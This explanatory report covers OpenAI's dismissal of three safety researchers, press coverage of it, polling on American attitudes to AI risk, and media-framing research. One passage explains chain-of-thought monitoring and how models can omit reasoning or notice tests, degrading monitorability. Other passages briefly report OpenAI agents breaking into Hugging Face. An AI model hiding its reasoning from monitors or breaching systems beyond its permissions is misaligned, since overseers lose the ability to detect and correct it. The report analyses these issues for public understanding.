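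Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and later told her it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a 9 October post on X, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Its public statements did not detail what any of the three had done.

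The researchers were more specific, in their letter and in separate posts on X:

| | Why OpenAI fired them, in their account | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes |
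| Balesni | He believes it was for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company, and kept his managers informed |

OpenAI could check much of this against its own records, such as Wang's requests to the IT department. If her account of them is accurate, it is hard to see why the company would dismiss her for that alone. It may have had other reasons, and an employer can have legal reasons not to discuss former staff in public. But when a company alleges a "pattern of misconduct" without giving an example, outsiders cannot assess the accusation, as was the case with the OpenAI board's accusation in November 2023.

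The researchers write in their letter that they do not "believe" they went beyond their jobs, which is a weaker claim than that they followed every rule. In their defences, Korbak and Balesni also accept that they had a lot of contact with outsiders. OpenAI and the two men may therefore agree about most of what happened but disagree about whether the rules allowed it. In that case, Korbak could be right that OpenAI fired him over METR, and OpenAI could sincerely describe the same conduct as mishandling information.

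Balesni's explanation makes the strongest claim with the least evidence. Only the people who made the decision know whether they wanted to protect the company's commercial interests, and neither side has published a document showing why they made it.

### The rumours and what the letter disclosed

Rumours also circulated inside OpenAI. One was that the three had leaked information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and colleagues deny it and write that they don't know who the source was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work. Another rumour concerned a board-level memo that someone had shared. The researchers say OpenAI never raised the memo with them, so they had no chance to respond. OpenAI did not accuse them of either in its statements of 1 and 9 October.

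The article in The Information touched on a serious safety problem. Many current models reason in written text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or other AI systems can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful or has noticed a test. This works only while the text reflects what the model is doing. A model can learn to leave things out, and developers could build one that reasons more in internal numbers that nobody can read.

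Korbak and colleagues write that the ability to monitor the most advanced models in this way "is degrading". Korbak had been investigating why monitorability had dropped in the Astra models, so the letter confirms that OpenAI's own staff had seen a drop. The three want OpenAI and its competitors to stop making changes that further reduce monitorability for as long as they rely on it for safety. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has said publicly that he wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures".

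The letter comes closer than Coxon's thread to what Forlini had asked for. In it, the three name a safety method, report that it is getting worse and propose a limit. They give no measurements, which they probably could not have published without revealing confidential information. Researchers may have to leave out such details to comply with the company's rules, which will make them seem vague.

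The other practical issue is what outside evaluators may see. On 12 September Sam Altman had publicly promised evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and the fired researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to restrict METR. They ask the company to keep the promise and to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor have a strong incentive to say very little.

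### How much attention each received

Coxon's thread reached people who do not normally follow AI. MindStudio counted more than 20 politicians who responded to it, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini heard about it from an arts reporter in a group chat where nobody else covers technology.

The firings got national coverage, but no view count allows a fair comparison of its reach with the thread's. NPR's headline, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), led with the researchers' side, while CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) led with the company's. Someone who saw only one of these headlines would have formed a view about whom to trust without learning what the three researchers had been working on.

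The ABC News story, by the Associated Press, linked the firings to incidents involving rogue AI agents and mentioned neither Coxon nor Robinson. This was more careful than the February coverage, which had presented unrelated departures as a wave. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the firings as part of a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. Of the four, it focused most clearly on the issue in dispute, and it appeared two weeks after the others. None of the headlines mentioned that OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor.

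## What surveys and experiments show about public understanding

Coverage of a dispute at an AI company can affect whether people have heard of the dispute, whether they know what it was about, how much they trust those involved, and how much they worry about AI. These can change separately. Someone might worry more about AI after hearing of Jacob Coxon's resignation without knowing what he wanted anyone to do, or learn the details of Sam Altman's dismissal without becoming more worried.

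Pollsters have asked a lot about worry, a little about trust, and hardly at all about whether people have heard of the disputes or understand them. No national poll seems to have tested whether people knew what was in dispute when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, when Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, or when Coxon resigned in September 2026. The evidence on awareness is mostly indirect. In a 2026 jury pool, for example, more people knew of Elon Musk than of Altman.

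### What ChatGPT users posted about

Users of r/ChatGPT were probably the large group of ordinary people most likely to follow events at OpenAI. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 of them, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to find recurring subjects and tracked how common each one was. They dropped subjects that were too general or too rare, along with those about images and product releases, which left 86. All but six concerned everyday use of ChatGPT or emotional engagement with it, such as using it for therapy. Predictions about the future of AI became much less common as people got used to the product, while posts about privacy increased.

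The study was not designed to show how long Altman's dismissal held these users' attention. It looked for changes after twelve model releases and averaged its figures over 30 days, which would obscure a change lasting only the five days of the crisis. Even if every post during those five days was about Altman, the forum's average of 125 posts a day would produce only 625 posts, less than 0.5% of the total.

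In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum had about 700 posts a day, and 27.2% of them complained about the new version, the removal of the old one or lost conversations. This suggests that many users care more about changes to ChatGPT than about who runs OpenAI, but comparing the two would require a similar count for November 2023. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male and white than the public, and people who never posted about Altman may still have read about him.

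### Trust in the companies and the government

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot.

Distrust was also high before Coxon's thread. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Altman. Amodei's worse result is odd, since Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. Perhaps young people have heard that claim and don't believe it, or perhaps many don't know who he is and are reluctant to say they trust him. A pollster could separate these explanations by first asking whether people had heard of him.

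Americans don't seem to trust the government much more on this subject. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In another poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

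Still, 86% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But the pollsters didn't ask who would write the standards or what they would test for, and many of the disputes inside the companies begin over those questions. People can support independent standards without having heard of any of these disputes.

### How many Americans fear for human survival

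In the same autumn 2026 poll, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Quinnipiac had released its March poll a week after the last interview. If the gap was similar this time, these interviews would have taken place well after Coxon's thread.

The wording makes it easy to say yes. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI could threaten human survival has good reason to be "somewhat concerned". Other polls asked about a stronger claim and found less concern. In March, YouGov asked about concern that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, so one might have expected a higher figure than for AI alone. Wording may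 not explain the whole difference, because YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for and six months of AI news separated the two polls.

The number is lower again when a poll asks how likely extinction is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The 25% in the headline are those who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. The headline is unfair to them, because people can care about a danger and still put the cost of living first. The figures also imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a top issue, so most of the 6% must have chosen AI for other reasons, such as jobs.

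Headlines in September often ignored these differences. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on the 16th. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, which is very different from being terrified of it.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after Coxon and his colleagues had warned mainly about systems that nobody can control, 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about AI agents.

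### Five surveys, and only one after the thread

Because wording matters so much, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Roser included only surveys that chose people at random, by calling random phone numbers or recruiting a panel from random addresses. He left out panels that anyone can join because their results can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random panel.

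| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
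| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% called AI extremely bad for society, 2% extremely good |

All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Only the Ipsos survey took place after 8 September, so the results show that Americans already disliked AI before Coxon's thread, but they are very weak evidence of the thread's effect. Pew's figures suggest that this dislike had been growing for years. In November 2021, Pew asked whether the increased use of "artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life" made people more excited or more concerned, and the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. By June 2026, when the question used the phrase "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead, the ratio was more than five to one.

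The pattern is also an American one. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Posts on X about OpenAI and Anthropic can reach people in all 37, so exposure to these disputes explains at most a small part of the differences between countries.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In 2026, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after the thread, and found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points.

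Earlier polls cast doubt on whether that number is a response to the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who said so in February at 63%. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll. In mid-September, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a poll in which only half of voters said so.

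| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | 71% | – | – | – |
| Poll reported by Gold | Published 16 September | 50% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

These figures probably differ because the pollsters asked different people in different ways. Real changes in opinion are a much less likely explanation, because opinion would have had to rise, fall by 21 points and then recover within two weeks of that fall.

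Even the Pew and AP-NORC polls, which look almost identical, are hard to compare. Pew reported 16% as "not sure" in February, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. If everyone who was unsure had said "too fast" when pressed, Pew's figure would have been 79% instead of 63%. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast may therefore have stayed the same between February and September or fallen by as much as 15 points, but these two polls give no evidence that it rose.

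CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Those two answers differ in much the same way as Amodei's plan and the temporary ban Coxon suggested. But choosing from a list doesn't show that people had heard of either proposal or thought about how anyone would enforce it.

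### Why a rise after 8 September would not prove that Coxon caused it

If a good poll had found more worry on 24 September than on 1 September, Coxon's thread would be only one of many possible causes. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of safety concerns (Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also mention President Trump's opposition to a slowdown and the prominence of data centres in the midterm campaigns. Ipsos began its October interviews the day after the researchers fired by OpenAI published their letter.

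Some of these causes also predated the thread. Between February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Among those with jobs, 41% worried about losing work to AI.

Garfinkle wrote that people were "far more afraid" than before. The best before-and-after comparison gives that claim mixed support at most. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a larger change before that, with the March figure 11 points higher than in April 2025. So neither the summer's incidents nor Coxon visibly changed how many Americans expect AI to harm them day to day,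 though they could have changed how many fear extinction.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could see the incidents and resignation posts, so something else must have affected how they responded. Politics is an obvious candidate, since Trump opposes slowing AI development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

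A real effect could also be too small for a poll to detect. If a fifth of adults heard about the thread, and it made an extra 10% of them worry, national worry would rise by two points. AP-NORC's poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2), so a two-point rise would be too small to distinguish from chance.

If a survey happened to be under way on 8 September, a better method would be to compare people interviewed just before the thread with people interviewed in the three days after it, before Amodei's essay. This would still measure the combined effect of the thread, the Wall Street Journal's story and the replies from Coxon's colleagues. People who answer a pollster on a Monday may also differ from those who answer on a Thursday. Interviewing the same people in August and again in mid-September would help with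 that problem, especially if researchers also asked what they had read.

### Strategy coverage and cynicism

Experiments can test for cause by randomly assigning what people read. The experiments most similar to accounts of AI company disputes are about election news. Strategy coverage presents politics as a contest and attributes politicians' actions to their wish to win, much as a personality frame attributes a resignation to ambition or resentment.

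Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson ran the best-known experiments, which they describe in *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997). They gave people several days of news about Philadelphia's 1991 mayoral election and, in later work, about the American health reform debate of 1993 and 1994. Some people got stories that focused on strategy, and others got stories that focused on the issues. Those who read or watched the strategy stories were more cynical about the politicians' motives.

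Later studies found limits to this effect. In *A Spiral of Cynicism for Some* (2001), Nicholas Valentino, Matthew Beckmann and Thomas Buhr found that it was concentrated among people without a party loyalty or a college degree. Claes de Vreese's Dutch experiment on news about the enlargement of the European Union (2004) found that the added cynicism faded when people saw no more such stories. Alon Zoizner combined more than thirty studies in *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (2021). On average, strategy coverage raised cynicism by about 0.3 standard deviations, which means that the average person who saw it was more cynical than about 62% of those who did not. It lowered knowledge of the policies under discussion by about the same number of standard deviations.

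The loss of knowledge is probably the finding that applies best to disputes at AI companies. A post about who betrayed Altman takes up attention that the reader could have spent on whether the board could supervise him. Few people have a lasting loyalty to an AI company, so the finding about people without a party suggests that many readers could be easy to influence. Both are guesses based on research about a different subject.

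The effect on cynicism is harder to apply to AI disputes on social media. If 74% of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, that trust has less room to fall. Cynicism can also be justified, as people who came to distrust OpenAI's leaders after reading its exit contracts had learned something true about how the company treated its staff. And in the experiments, researchers asked people to read or watch news stories, while people on X scroll past most posts and see more of the kind they respond to.

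### How people explain disagreement between experts

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, while Nathan Lambert thought extinction too unlikely to discuss. A reader who sees both views might explain the disagreement by concluding that one expert has something to gain, that one is incompetent, or that nobody can yet know.

In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement: Bias and incompetence or a complex and random world?* (2017), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked Americans to judge possible reasons for disputes between experts. The answers varied with people's education and ability, so two readers can draw opposite lessons from the same dispute. The study mainly measured which explanations people already favour. It did not test whether a personality frame makes them more likely to suspect bias, or whether an issue frame makes them more likely to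 accept that the evidence is uncertain.

Online accounts of AI disputes often give one of these explanations. David Sacks said that billionaires' money was behind the warnings, and Altman's supporters described the old board as amateurs. Widely shared posts less often explain why the evidence itself allows disagreement, for example because nobody has tested a method of control on a system more intelligent than people.

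People are sometimes right to suspect bias in these disputes. Scientists who disagree about the climate seldom have a financial stake in the outcome, whereas almost everyone who has worked at OpenAI or Anthropic has had a financial interest in one of them. Even so, two researchers with no such interest could disagree about whether more powerful systems will be controllable.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

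Stanusch and Rogers are among many critics who argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

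The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but, at least over a few minutes, did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experimental findings carry over fairly well to someone who sees Coxon's first post, since a post on X is about as long as a headline, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of months of such posts. They also can't settle the critics' stronger argument, which is about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures limited time, so a bill on extinction could delay one on discrimination even if every voter cared about both. To test that, researchers would have to track what reporters covered and lawmakers debated before and after a warning spread.

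### An experiment on the three frames

No published experiment seems to have compared personality, ideology and issue versions of the same dispute at an AI company. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. The invented company whose chief executive cuts testing from eight weeks to three would suit it well, because participants would have no existing opinions of the people involved.

Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. Three groups would each read a different account of the manager's resignation, one stressing the missed promotion, one the manager's effective altruism group and one the unfinished network test. The fourth group would read about something unrelated. The three accounts should contain the same facts and differ only in headline, order and emphasis. Otherwise, people who read the account stressing the test would know more about it simply because the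 other accounts had left it out.

Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions:

- Awareness: what happened at the company?
- Knowledge: which test had not finished, and who had the power to approve the release?
- Trust: how far do they trust the manager, the chief executive and AI researchers in general?
- Worry: how concerned are they about AI-assisted hacking, job losses and human extinction?

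They should also say what, if anything, the company ought to change, because a frame can affect the remedy people prefer without affecting how worried they are.

Effects from short texts are often small, so the sample has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

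people in each, or about 1,600 in all. De Vreese's result is a reason to question them again a week or two later. If a third dropped out in between, the study would need to start with about 2,400.

Random assignment would still not account for how people online choose what to read. A fifth group could see all three headlines and pick one. If most of them chose the promotion headline, the issue version might teach the public very little even if it were the most informative of the three.
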